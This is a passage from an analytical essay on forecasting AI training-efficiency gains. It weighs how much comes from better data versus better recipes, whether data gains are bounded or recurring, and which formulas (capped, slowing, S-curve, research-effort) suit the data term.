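| Newer text | 6 | 6 | 1.0 OOM (10x) |
| Newer recipe | 3 | 6 | 0.5 OOM (3.2x) |
| Both | 9 | 7.5 | 1.2 OOM (16x) |

The scores add up exactly, but the joint multiplier is 16x, not the 32x we would get by multiplying the separate gains. The gains would multiply only if every line had the same slope.

The gap could have other causes. The 88% summarises all 49 pairs, whereas the joint gain compares only the oldest pair with the newest. Recipe and text could interact strongly in those two pairs without lowering the overall fit by much. Patel and Han also trained each pair only once, so noise could hide an interaction or create a false one.

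Gundlach and colleagues found the same problem within recipes. They reverted four components of a modern transformer to their versions from around 2017. Multiplying the gains they had measured for each component separately predicts a difference of 3.55x, but reverting all four together made a difference of only 1.33x. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates each part's contribution.

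The analogy applies less clearly to text, since a 2019 recipe is not obviously incompatible with 2025 web pages. The size of the shortfall also depends on the method. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs instead of curves fitted to many runs, the estimate rose from 1.33x to 2.7x.

### What this means for a data term

A forecaster should divide the joint rate among its sources rather than add up separately measured gains. The separate rates sum to 0.18 + 0.09 = 0.27 OOMs a year, while the joint rate is 0.20. Over five years, using the sum adds nearly 0.4 OOMs, which gives about 2.4 times the effective compute that the joint rate implies.

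How to divide the joint rate depends on which improvement comes first. Suppose that both separate gains are measured from the 2019 pair. If the newer text comes first, it contributes 12.0x and the newer recipe adds only 1.25x to reach 15x. If the recipe comes first, it contributes 3.7x and the text adds 4.1x. Averaging the two orders, as Shapley values do, gives a figure in between:

| Order | Gain from text | Gain from recipe | Data share |
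|---|---|---|---|
| Text first | 12.0x | 1.25x | 92% |
| Recipe first | 4.1x | 3.7x | 52% |
| Average of both orders | 7.0x | 2.1x | 72% |

Measuring both gains backwards from the 2025 pair would give the same average. This average splits the joint rate into 0.14 OOM a year for data and 0.06 for everything else. The 65% from the simple calculation lies within the range of 52% to 92%, so it is still a usable central figure, though the range is wide.

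This also affects forecasts that cap the data term. An ordinary forecast treats the terms as independent, so when data gains stop, growth falls from 0.20 to 0.06 OOM a year. But in the table, a newer recipe gives a larger gain when the text has not improved (3.7x against 1.25x). If that pattern holds, recipes alone would still provide about 0.09 OOM a year after data gains stop. Capping the data term would then reduce forecast growth by somewhat less than the data share suggests.

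The forecaster must also choose between the measured rate of data gains and data's share of the measured progress. The measured rate gives a data term of 0.14 to 0.18 OOM a year, or about 1.4x to 1.5x. Applying a share of 65% to 72% to the benchmark-based software rate of 6x a year gives 0.51 to 0.56 OOM, or 3.2x to 3.6x. The second method assumes that all the progress not captured in the experiment splits between data and algorithms in the same proportion as the progress that was.

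The experiment's 1.57x a year is far below even the 3x that Ho and colleagues estimated. Patel and Han suggest several reasons for the gap. Some recipe improvements only help in larger models or with longer texts, and the experiment left out better tokenizers. These are mostly improvements to the model, so including them would lower the share of progress credited to data. Including expert-written data and practice tasks, which the experiment also left out, would raise it.

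For the data term, 0.14 OOM is a reasonable low estimate and 0.5 a reasonable high one. Forecasters should not apply either share to the loss-based 3x rate.

### What the experiment leaves out

Most of the collections are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Patel and Han did not test synthetic text, text from new sources or material that developers buy from experts. Yet in an earlier essay, *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel argues that AI systems have improved mainly because developers added more and better data of these kinds. He writes that each new skill takes at least hundreds of experts to produce example answers and scoring rules. As evidence for the role of data, he notes that open models trail the best closed models by only about four months. He argues that followers can extract data from a leading model through its public interface, but not its training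 tricks.

Fast copying doesn't show that data put the leader ahead. A model's answers reflect everything its developer did, including the algorithms and the compute, so followers who train on those answers benefit from all of it.

The experiment also doesn't cover post-training, which may account for most of the recent progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models on unseen text before any post-training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower is better. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 despite coming out almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training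 and reasoning models.

The chart may be misleading, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer during the period and admits that its test set is small. But if Mowshowitz is right, a share measured only on pre-training applies to little of the improvement in those years.

For post-training, the data share may not have a stable value. Developers now train models on problems with answers that a program can check, using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct solutions. The problems would be of little use without this method, which can't work without problems, so whichever came second would appear to have produced the whole gain. In Patel and Han's results, the order of the improvements moves the data share between 52% and 92%. Here, the order could move the share from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

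The measured gain also depends on the benchmark. Patel and Han expect that tests of coding or problem-solving would give very different numbers and favor different kinds of text. The Pile, which includes code and research papers, might do much better on such tests. The ranking of data recipes can change even between general measures. The recipe from GPT-NeoX, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, beat GPT-2's recipe on loss but trailed it on OLMES at 10^19 FLOP.

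One reader of the experiment argued that Patel and Han should have used perplexity, a measure of loss, because it is the usual way to compare models before post-training. Pachocki also wants developers to adopt it as a common measure. Using perplexity would reduce the noise, but loss misses much of the gain from better text.

The 12.0x also leaves out the compute it took to run UltraFineWeb's classifier over a very large number of pages. That compute is probably small when divided among all the developers who reuse the collection.

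Finally, a compute multiplier misses part of what newer recipes do. As runs grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and Patel and Han think model research mainly contributed by making such large runs possible. Their small runs would not reveal this benefit. A 35% share for recipes therefore does not mean that AI developers could have reached today's models with 35% of the research on architectures and optimisers.

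### A check against the falling cost of GPT-2

People sometimes use the cost of reproducing an old model as a simpler measure of progress. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, based on a Reddit thread from that year and a published description of the model. His project nanochat beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests for about $73. The cost fell roughly 600x in seven years, or about 2.5x a year.

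The 600x fall in cost combines cheaper hardware with better software and better text. Training GPT-2 took 32 chips for 168 hours, or 5,376 chip-hours at $8 each. Training Nanochat took 8 chips for about 3 hours, or 24 chip-hours at $3 each. So the number of chip-hours fell by about 220x and the price of each by about 2.7x.

The newer chips are also much faster. If we assume each did five times as much useful arithmetic an hour as the 2019 chips, the saving in FLOP would be about 44x. At ten times as much, it would be 22x. Patel and Han's joint rate of 1.57x a year gives about 24x over seven years, so the two results are roughly compatible, but the comparison depends heavily on the assumed chip speed.

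Some of nanochat's later gains came from faster arithmetic rather than better algorithms or text. Its developers cut the training time from 3.04 to 2.76 hours partly by using less precise arithmetic, which speeds up each operation without reducing the number of operations. This lowers the cost of training but does not raise the compute multiplier.

Better text certainly accounts for part of the 600x. Nanochat was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages linked from Reddit. But the cost figures can't show how much the text contributed, because the recipe changed too. Measuring that would require running nanochat's recipe on text like GPT-2's.

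## Deciding which data gains can run out

Patel and Han found that newer text made pre-training about 12 times more efficient over six years. Whether a forecaster can extend that trend depends on whether better data keeps adding gains or provides a one-time improvement, after which efficiency levels off. The two look the same while developers are still collecting the one-time improvement.

Suppose that cleaning up web text can make training at most 16x more efficient, and that developers collect this gain at 2x a year. Efficiency doubles every year for four years, and then there is nothing left to clean. Developers keep the 16x gain, but cleaning adds no further growth. Now suppose instead that developers invent a new kind of training data every year, each worth 2x. Efficiency again doubles every year for four years, but it also doubles in the fifth. Growth over the first four years is the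 same in both cases, so a forecaster has to look at where the gains came from to tell them apart.

A steady trend can also consist entirely of one-time gains. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the straight lines in AI progress come from many hard-won advances, each of which can feel like a huge deal to the people working on it. The line stays straight only because new advances keep arriving, which he attributes to exponential growth in developers' effort. So even though each data gain has a limit, a forecaster still needs to know whether developers can keep finding new ones, and how much effort that will take.

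### Three questions to ask of each data gain

- Is the stock fixed? If developers are choosing among material that already exists, there is a best possible choice, and better methods can only approach it.
- Does the gain repeat when developers repeat the work? Running the same filter over the same pages a second time achieves nothing. Some work does recur, but only to preserve an old gain, and that adds no growth either.
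- Does the cost of the next gain rise? If it does, the gain continues only while budgets grow fast enough to pay for it.

Rising costs can stop gains from better data even when the data has not run out. Suppose a developer spends 5% as much on data as on compute, and has to double that percentage every year to keep getting the same gain. The percentage would reach 80% after four years and 160% after five. The developer would presumably stop raising it well before then.

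Filtering and mixing web text, which Patel and Han call consumption of a finite stock, is the clearest case of a gain that can run out. People keep posting new pages, but in a 2026 interview with Patel, Greenblatt guessed that the growth of the web has mattered quite a bit less than better curation. Larger training runs also limit how strict a filter can be. If a web archive holds 100 trillion tokens and a run needs 10 trillion, the developer can keep the best tenth. A run that needs 30 trillion must use the best 30% or go through the best tenth three times. Patel and Han write that dozens of passes over a small, clean collection work worse than one larger collection of lower average quality. The gain from filtering could therefore shrink as training compute grows.

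A model can produce as much rewritten or synthetic text as a developer will pay for. But a rewritten page contains roughly the same facts as the original, and a second rewrite by the same model will probably help less than the first. Better models may write better text, so the gain can repeat, but only as fast as those models improve. The prospects for continued gains are better when something outside the model checks its output. For example, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, and the rules of the game determined who had won.

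Distillation gives a one-time gain relative to the teacher. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that small distilled models keep getting better as the large models behind them do. That improvement comes from better teachers, which a forecast already counts elsewhere. Suppose distillation lets a small model match one trained with 10x the compute. If the method stays the same, next year's student will have a better teacher but the same 10x advantage.

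Newly made expert data and training environments, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program with tasks to complete, are the best candidates for a recurring gain. For Epoch AI's *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (2026), Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at companies that build or use environments. Each task is useful for a limited time. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails, and one interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Developers can then commission harder tasks, so the supply of tasks isn't fixed. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, though an especially complex software task can cost $20,000. Interviewees also said quality control gets difficult at scale, and one founder found managing experts harder than recruiting them. Each further gain therefore probably costs more, although the interviews don't show how prices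 have changed over time.

### The case for a ceiling

Patel and Han worry that if synthetic text adds little, the main source of pre-training progress would stall, because developers can curate a fixed set of pages only so far. They say they have no active reason to expect this. Their argument supports a ceiling on gains from curating web text, but it doesn't settle whether the other gains in the data term are bounded.

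Byrnes makes a more general argument about optimisations, his term for work that makes a particular training setup run faster on particular hardware, such as using less precise arithmetic or finding better ways to divide the work among chips. He thinks engineers who start from a slapdash version might gain 20x, and that perhaps 3x would still be available many months later. He does not believe that such work can yield 10x after two years, 100x after four and 1,000x after six, because a chip can't run at more than 100% of its rated speed and a number can't take up less than one bit.

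Engineers still never run out of this work, because each new generation of chips and each larger cluster brings new inefficiencies. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their rated speed. It buys more chips, drops to 40% because of the extra communication between them, and works its way back to 60%. The engineers have accomplished a lot, but the company uses its chips no more efficiently than before. A forecaster should therefore ask whether the work keeps raising efficiency, not just whether it continues.

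Part of this argument carries over to data. For a given archive, model and set of tests, some selection of pages gives the highest score, and no filter can beat it. Some data work also resembles the engineers' work in that it only maintains earlier gains. Greenblatt notes that environments can become obsolete, and he expects progress in making data to transfer less well to models several years later than other algorithmic progress does. If so, some of each year's spending on data would only replace what no longer works.

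But the argument doesn't show where a ceiling on data gains lies. A company whose chips run at 60% of their rated speed knows it can speed them up by at most 1.67x, but nobody can calculate the score that the best possible selection of web pages would produce. The argument also assumes a fixed setup, and adding a new kind of data changes the setup and can raise the best achievable score. Byrnes himself treats data as a separate category and proposes no ceiling for it. He thinks better data is almost definitely improving the best models, but he doesn't know how much compute it saves. He also says he has no experience training language models.

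The case for a ceiling on gains from expert-made data rests on cost. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge compares the industry's payments to experts with the era of expert systems, when engineers tried to write specialists' knowledge into programs as rules. He expects covering every human skill this way would be excessively expensive and take a very long time. He also thinks cheap gains from data may slow down, although he sees signs that better algorithms could replace them and keep the overall trend going.

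### The case for gains that recur

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project answered Millidge with an opposite hypothesis. AI companies, he suggested, have built a pipeline that does three things:

1. It identifies economically valuable skills that current models lack.
2. It collects data or builds environments that teach those skills.
3. It includes them in the next big training run.

Kokotajlo thinks this could automate most jobs within about a decade, even if the resulting models still learned far less efficiently than people. He adds that models already generalise somewhat to tasks they never trained on, so each new skill may need less data than the last. Models also write some of the pipeline's code. He does not claim to know whether he or Millidge is closer to the truth, but he gives his own hypothesis substantial weight.

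A constant supply of new skills does not produce a constant multiplier. Suppose the multiplier from data is proportional to the number of skills a model has learned. If the model starts with 10 skills and gains 10 a year, the multiplier grows by 2x in the first year, 1.5x in the second and 1.33x in the third. To keep doubling it, the company would have to add 10 skills, then 20, then 40. A steady data term therefore requires the number of skills added each year to grow exponentially. Automation and generalisation might allow that, but Kokotajlo had no figures for either. He wanted to know what it would cost to give every major job the treatment that maths and coding receive, and how fast AI would reduce that cost.

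The value of the pipeline also depends on the milestone being forecast. Teaching a model to file expense reports brings it closer to a milestone defined as doing most office work, but does little to bring it closer to one defined by long programming tasks.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel objects to building skills into models one at a time. He argues that if models soon learn on the job, the pre-built skills will be pointless. Progress could then be fast, but it would no longer come from the spending on environments that the data term extrapolates. If models don't soon learn on the job, developers will have to keep paying for every skill.

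Greenblatt expects data gains to continue for a different reason. He thinks they depend mainly on research, and only a little on how much companies pay experts. He estimates that AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company froze its spending on expert-written or expert-labeled examples at about $100 million a year. He thinks environments have improved since 2024 mostly because researchers learned which ones to build and because AI systems now do much of the building. He describes the move from OpenWebText to FineWeb, a newer and better filtered web collection, as an algorithmic improvement because researchers can find such gains by running experiments.

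Patel replied that companies pay a great deal for expert data, citing a press report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, which builds environments. Greenblatt answered that they spend perhaps 10 to 20 times as much on compute. Patel then compared data to oil, which is about 1.5% of GDP although the economy would halt without it. The comparison shows that a small share of spending can be essential, but Greenblatt's estimate is about freezing spending on data, and an economy could cope far better with a frozen oil supply than with none. Neither had a measurement, but Greenblatt suggested comparing today's post-training methods using very few human experts with 2024's methods using a great many. He expects today's methods to do quite well.

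Even if Greenblatt is right that research drives data gains, those gains can still run out. Researchers have found better ways to filter the web, but the web is a limited stock, and further research can only find the best filter sooner. His argument is much stronger for environments, where researchers are working out how to make new material.

The distinction between steady and bounded gains also applies to Greenblatt's claim that AI systems will speed up data work. He thinks this work is especially easy to automate, because most labelling needs decent judgement but no more expertise than the model has. Patel and Han accept that automated research might greatly speed up the kind of data progress they measured. But suppose better filtering can yield only another 3x, which developers would reach in two years without AI's help. If AI doubles their speed, they will reach it in one year. From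 the end of the second year, forecasts with and without the speedup will show the same 3x gain.

Faster work on environments can bring a lasting gain because it lowers the cost of making the next one. The size of this effect is unclear. In 2025, Greenblatt expected it to build up gradually and have little visible effect on overall progress. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho suggests that AI systems might drive very rapid progress just by building better environments, but he doesn't know how far this could go. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell identifies one possible limit: even millions of automated researchers might make slow progress if they can't divide up their work and recombine it.

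Patel and Greenblatt disagree mainly about transfer, meaning how much training on some tasks improves a model at others. Developers can put a programming task in a simulation and grade it automatically, but they can't easily do that with running a business for a year or negotiating a trade deal. If skills learned in gradable tasks don't transfer to these, the gains from environments are limited by what a grader can check. Greenblatt thinks transfer already looks reasonable, since models have improved greatly since GPT-4 even at work that is hard to grade. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* criticizes Patel's view and calls it a mistake even to ask which skills developers will have data for. The interviews on environments give a more mixed picture. One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities.

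### Splitting the data term

These arguments suggest a rule for dividing the data term into a bounded part and a recurring part:

1. Leave out distillation when forecasting a capability that no model has yet, because it can't take a developer past the best existing model.
2. Put filtering and mixing in the bounded part.
3. Put rewritten and synthetic text there too, unless something outside the model checks the output.
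4. Put expert data and environments in the recurring part if they teach skills that the milestone requires and that a grader can check. Otherwise, treat them as bounded.
5. Reduce the recurring rate if spending on new data is likely to grow more slowly than the cost of the next gain.
6. If AI is expected to speed up data work, shorten the time it takes to reach the ceiling in the bounded part, and raise the rate in the recurring part.

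Patel and Han tested only selections of existing text, so the low estimate of 0.14 OOM a year for the data term belongs entirely in the bounded part. A forecaster who prefers the high estimate of 0.5 has another 0.36 to divide among sources that Patel and Han did not test. Suppose the forecaster attributes 0.10 to synthetic text, 0.06 to undisclosed distillation, and 0.20 to expert data and environments. If synthetic text is bounded, expert data and environments recur, and distillation is left out of the data term, the bounded part is 0.24 and the recurring part is 0.20. The data term then starts at 0.44 OOM a year and falls to 0.20 once the bounded gains run out.

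Nobody has measured how the 0.36 divides, so the forecaster should also run the calculation with the 0.20 in the bounded part. That version probably overstates the slowdown if it leaves the rest of the forecast unchanged. Greenblatt argues that when companies put more effort into environments, they take it from other work that was nearly as productive. If data gains ran out, companies could move researchers back to that work, and progress in algorithms would make up some of the loss.

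## Choosing a formula for the data term

After dividing the data term into a bounded part and a recurring part, a forecaster needs a formula that gives the gain from each part at any future date. Six candidates are worth considering, and they share these symbols:

- D is the further compute multiplier from better data, counted from the forecast's start date, so it should be 1x on that date.
- t is the number of years since the start date.
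- g is the growth rate of D at the start, in OOMs a year.
- L is the ceiling, and a is the same ceiling in OOMs, so L = 10^a.

| Name | Formula | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | D = 10^(gt) | Grows at the same rate forever |
| Capped multiplier | D = L × (1 − exp(−10^(gt)/L)) | Nearly steady until close to the ceiling, then flat |
| Slowing from the start | log10 D = a × (1 − exp(−gt/a)) | Growth falls every year |
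| S-curve | log10 D follows a logistic curve | Growth may rise before it falls |
| Research effort | log10 D = a × (1 − exp(−ρ × log10 E / a)) | Growth depends on cumulative effort, E |
| Successive sources | log10 D is a sum of bounded gains | Growth depends on how often new sources arrive |

Here exp(x) means e^x, where e is about 2.718. The examples below use g = 0.31, which is about 2x a year and near the middle of the 0.14 to 0.5 OOM range. They use a ceiling of a = 1, or 10x, because it is a round number.

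### The steady term

The steady formula needs only a growth rate. At 0.31 OOM a year, better data multiplies effective compute by 10 after 3.2 years, by 100 after 6.5 years and by about 1,260 after 10 years.

Many forecasters use this formula without discussing data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* notes that many forecasts assume that training efficiency grows exponentially regardless of the level of compute. A recent example is *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which multiplies the gains from better hardware, larger investment and more efficient algorithms to get a growth rate of 10x a year, and calls that conservative.

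### Capping the multiplier

The simplest way to add a limit is to let the multiplier grow steadily at first and level off as it nears a ceiling L. In the capped formula, x = 10^(gt)/L is the steady multiplier as a fraction of that ceiling. When x is small, 1 − exp(−x) is close to x, so D is close to 10^(gt). When x is large, exp(−x) is close to 0, so D is close to L.

| Steady multiplier as a share of the ceiling | Capped D as a share of the steady multiplier | Shortfall (OOM) |
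|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5% | 0.002 |
| 10% | 95% | 0.02 |
| 100% | 63% | 0.20 |
| 1,000% | 10% | 1.00 |

The capped term therefore follows the steady line until it is about one OOM from the ceiling. With a ceiling of 1,000x and growth of 0.31 OOM a year, the steady multiplier reaches 100x after 6.5 years, when the capped one is at 95x.

The formula has a small error at the start date. At t = 0, D should be 1x, but with a ceiling of 10x it is 10 × (1 − exp(−0.1)), or 0.95x. The forecast begins by taking away 5% of the effective compute that developers already have. The error is worse for lower ceilings: D starts at 0.85x if the ceiling is 3x, and at 0.79x if it is 2x. A small change removes it:

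D = 1 + (L − 1) × (1 − exp(−(10^(gt) − 1)/(L − 1)))

This version starts at exactly 1x with a growth rate of exactly g, and it still approaches L. With a 10x ceiling, it gives 0.82 OOM after 3.2 years, compared with 0.80 for the uncorrected formula.

### An early precedent: the Direct Approach model

Epoch AI used the capped formula in its 2023 Direct Approach model. The model forecast when developers could train transformative AI, meaning AI whose wide use would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The model is now of historical interest. Its software growth rate came from computer vision, and Epoch AI switched off the interactive version in March 2024. But it shows how a forecaster can put a limit on software progress, using two equations:

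κ(v, l) = l × (1 − exp(−v/l))

A(t) = κ(10^((t − 2022) × r), 10^a)

A(t) is the accumulated multiplier from all algorithmic progress by year t, and r is its growth rate in OOMs a year. The function κ keeps any quantity v below a limit l. Epoch AI also used κ to keep spending on a training run below a maximum share of the world economy.

Epoch AI ran the model many times, drawing new random inputs each time. The ceiling a has a median of about 5.2 OOM, or roughly 160,000x. The growth rate r is the product of two draws, a base rate averaging 0.55 OOM a year and an adjustment factor with a median of about 0.66. The factor allows for progress towards transformative AI being slower or faster than in computer vision. The two draws together give about 0.37 OOM a year.

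At those values the steady multiplier reaches the ceiling after 5.2 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 14 years, around 2036. The model's median date for transformative AI was 2029. By then the steady multiplier would have grown by about 2.6 OOM, to 0.25% of the ceiling, so the cap would reduce it by about a tenth of one percent. The cap matters mainly in runs with a low ceiling. About one run in six has a ceiling below 2.7 OOM, which growth at the median rate reaches in a little over seven years.

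These inputs are rough. The ceiling came from a poll of Epoch AI's staff. The post's main text gives a base growth rate of 0.4 OOM a year, while the appendix uses 0.55. At 0.4, the ceiling would be almost 20 years away.

A forecaster who wants to cap only data gains can reuse κ but not the ceiling of 5.2 orders of magnitude, which applies to all algorithmic progress combined. The function's start-date error is too small to notice with a ceiling that high, but it becomes noticeable with a ceiling of 3x or 10x.

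### Slowing from the start

The third formula applies the limit to log10 D instead of D. Growth at any moment is then proportional to the OOMs still to be gained:

growth = g × (1 − log10 D / a)

When developers have collected half of the available OOMs, growth has halved. With g = 0.31 and a 10x ceiling, that takes 2.2 years. The table compares the gain under the three formulas, in OOMs:

| Years | Steady | Capped multiplier | Slowing from the start |
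|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| 3.2 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 1.55 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 3.10 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

After 3.2 years, the steady multiplier reaches the 10x ceiling, while the capped multiplier is 6.3x and the slowing one is 4.3x. The two bounded formulas give the same first-year figure only because of the start-date error. With that error corrected, the capped multiplier gains 0.30 OOM in the first year.

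If the ceiling is 10x, the choice between the two bounded formulas has a modest effect. They never differ by more than about 0.2 OOM, while by year ten both are more than 2 OOM below the steady line. The choice matters more if the ceiling is high. With a ceiling of 1,000x, the steady multiplier reaches the ceiling after 9.7 years, when the capped formula gives 2.8 OOM and the slowing formula gives 1.9.

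The capped formula suits a limit that has no effect until developers have nearly reached it. The slowing formula is a better fit when people take the easiest gains first, so that each further OOM takes more work than the last. Filtering web text looks more like the second case, since removing duplicates and garbled pages is easier than predicting which of the remaining pages a model will learn most from.

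### A measured case: repeated text

Nobody has published a fitted curve for how the gains from better data approach a limit. Researchers have measured a related kind of saturation, which happens when a developer runs out of new text and trains on the same text for multiple passes, called epochs.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. They wanted to know how many fresh tokens would give the same loss as a given amount of repetition. They supposed that each time a model sees a token again, the token is worth a fixed fraction (1 − δ) of what it was worth the time before. The value of U unique tokens after R repetitions is then a shrinking series:

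U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + ... + (1 − δ)^R U

If δ is small, this sum is close to a simpler expression:

effective tokens = U + U × R* × (1 − exp(−R/R*)), where R* = (1 − δ)/δ

When R is small, repeated tokens are worth nearly as much as fresh ones. As R grows, the total approaches U × (1 + R*). Muennighoff and colleagues estimated R* at about 15.4, so a repeated corpus can be worth at most 16.4 times its size in fresh data. According to the formula, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh data, 16 are worth 10.6, and 100 are worth 16.4. The early part of the curve agrees well with individual runs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion tokens.

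This formula becomes the corrected capped formula when a developer trains on a fixed corpus and increases the number of training tokens by the same factor every year. Total tokens are then 10^(gt) times the corpus, so R = 10^(gt) − 1. Substituting this and L = 1 + R* into the formula gives the corrected version exactly. The capped shape is therefore a reasonable description of developers using a finite stock of data at an exponentially growing rate.

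The 16.4x is not a ceiling for the data term. Repetition uses more compute to get value from the same text, while better data gets more value from the same compute. The experiment supports the general shape of the curve, and it also shows how hard it is to find the ceiling, even with hundreds of controlled runs. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted several versions of their formula to the same 182 runs:

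| Version | Most that repetition can be worth | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Only repeated tokens lose value | 3.9x | 0.74 |
| Repeated tokens and surplus parameters lose value (the published formula) | 16.4x | 0.78 |
| The same, using the exact series | 96x | 0.81 |

The version with the highest ceiling fits slightly better than the others. Muennighoff and colleagues chose the 16.4x version because it has fewer terms and is easier to interpret. A forecaster with only a handful of yearly data points should not expect to estimate a ceiling from them.

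The formula also can't represent repetition making the loss worse. This happened in some heavily repeated runs, and Muennighoff and colleagues removed such outliers before fitting. Chai and Xiong (2026) tested this on smaller models in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* Among the repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter did worse than the single pass, which no formula of this kind allows. When they replaced the discount on repeated tokens with an added penalty that grows with repetition, the typical error across 175 runs fell from 13% to 3%.

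Chai and Xiong also found that the point of saturation depends on the number of training tokens per parameter. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five epochs when a model had up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs when it had 300. The 2023 formula puts that point at about 25 epochs regardless of this ratio. The two experiments used different models and training methods, which may explain part of the disagreement.

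Better methods can move the limit too. In *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues kept the text fixed and found that the best weight decay, a setting that discourages a model from memorising, was 30 times larger than standard practice. With it, loss kept falling as they made the model bigger, whereas simply repeating the text had led to overfitting. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses the 2023 formula to compare how much two types of language model can gain from repeated text. In both cases, the ceiling depends on how the text is used as well as on the text itself. A forecaster who sets a ceiling on filtering gains is likewise assuming that training methods won't change which selection of pages is best.

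### The S-curve

Growth in a new source of data may speed up before it slows. Practice environments, for example, may still be in an early phase in which developers are learning how to build them. A logistic curve, or S-curve, can describe this:

G(t) = K / (1 + exp(−s × (t − m)))

log10 D = G(t) − G(0)

G is the total gain from the source in OOMs, including gains before the start date, and K is its upper limit. The midpoint m is the year when G grows fastest, and s sets how steep the curve is. The ceiling on gains after the start date is a = K − G(0).

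Matching the curve to a given g and a leaves one quantity free, the gain that developers had already collected by the start date, G(0). It has a large effect. With g = 0.31 and a = 1, the results after 3.2 years are:

- If the past gain is 0.25 OOM, growth climbs to 0.48 OOM a year within the first year, and D reaches 0.97 OOM.
- If the past gain is 1 OOM, growth is at its peak on the start date, and D reaches 0.76 OOM.
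- If the past gain is very large, the curve becomes identical to the formula that slows from the start, and D reaches 0.63 OOM.

The S-curve requires an estimate of the past gain, which is hard to establish because it depends on the chosen start date. Patel and Han measured a 12.0x gain from newer text since 2019, but people were cleaning training text before then. The S-curve is therefore better as a stress test for a young source of gains than as a default. For mature work such as web filtering, the formula in which gains slow from the start requires one fewer guess.

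### Gains driven by research effort

The formulas so far depend only on the date. Economists who study innovation usually make progress depend on how much research people do:

dD/dt = c × E^λ × D^(1 − β)

The left side is the speed at which D rises, c is a constant, and here E is the research effort at that moment. If λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. If β is above 0, each further proportional gain is harder to find than the last. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses this law for the quality of AI software as a whole, as do Whitfill and colleagues. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's model and GATE use a law from the same family.

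Tadepalli (2026) explains the reason for β in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Researchers can find each idea only once, and they have already used some of the easiest, such as removing duplicated text from web data. He combines λ and β into a single ratio, the returns to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. His central estimate for AI efficiency in general, not only gains from data, is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

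Progress slows under this law but never stops. With returns of 1, for example, D doubles each time cumulative effort doubles. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, adds a ceiling. Each time software doubles, its model subtracts a fixed amount from the returns, chosen so that they reach zero at the ceiling. If returns start at 1.2 and the ceiling is ten doublings away, each doubling removes 0.12. This ceiling applies to all software, and AI systems do the research in the model, so better software also means more effort. Forethought warns that this way of lowering the returns is very specific and could be too aggressive or too conservative.

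A forecaster can apply the same rule to data alone. Let E now stand for cumulative effort on data, as a multiple of its level on the start date, and ρ for the returns on that date. If returns fall in a straight line with each OOM gained, the solution is:

log10 D = a × (1 − exp(−ρ × log10 E / a))

If cumulative effort grows at a constant rate, log10 E is that rate times t, and this becomes the formula that slows from the start, with g equal to ρ times the growth rate of effort. So that formula has a hidden condition, which is that effort on data keeps growing exponentially. The table shows what happens with returns of 1 and a 10x ceiling if it does not:

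| Effort on data | Gain after 3.2 years (OOM) | Gain after 10 years (OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly effort stays at its starting level | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Cumulative effort grows about 2x a year | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Cumulative effort grows about 4x a year | 0.86 | 1.00 |

In the first row, growth still starts at 0.31 OOM a year, but cumulative effort then grows by a constant amount instead of a constant factor. The last row reaches the same ceiling sooner, and might describe developers who use AI systems to do much more data work.

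Deciding what counts as research effort is difficult in practice. Whitfill and colleagues count only the compute that developers use for experiments. This is a fair approximation for filtering, where researchers find improvements by training test models, and it implies that gains from filtering should slow whenever compute growth does. For expert-written data, spending on experts would be a better measure. Developers publish neither their experiment compute nor their spending on experts, so the research-effort formula is most useful in forecasts that already model research inputs for all software.

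### One bounded source after another

A sum of bounded sources can represent the steady trend that Greenblatt describes, in which new advances keep replacing old ones:

log10 D = sum over all sources of aᵢ × (1 − exp(−gᵢ × (t − tᵢ)/aᵢ))

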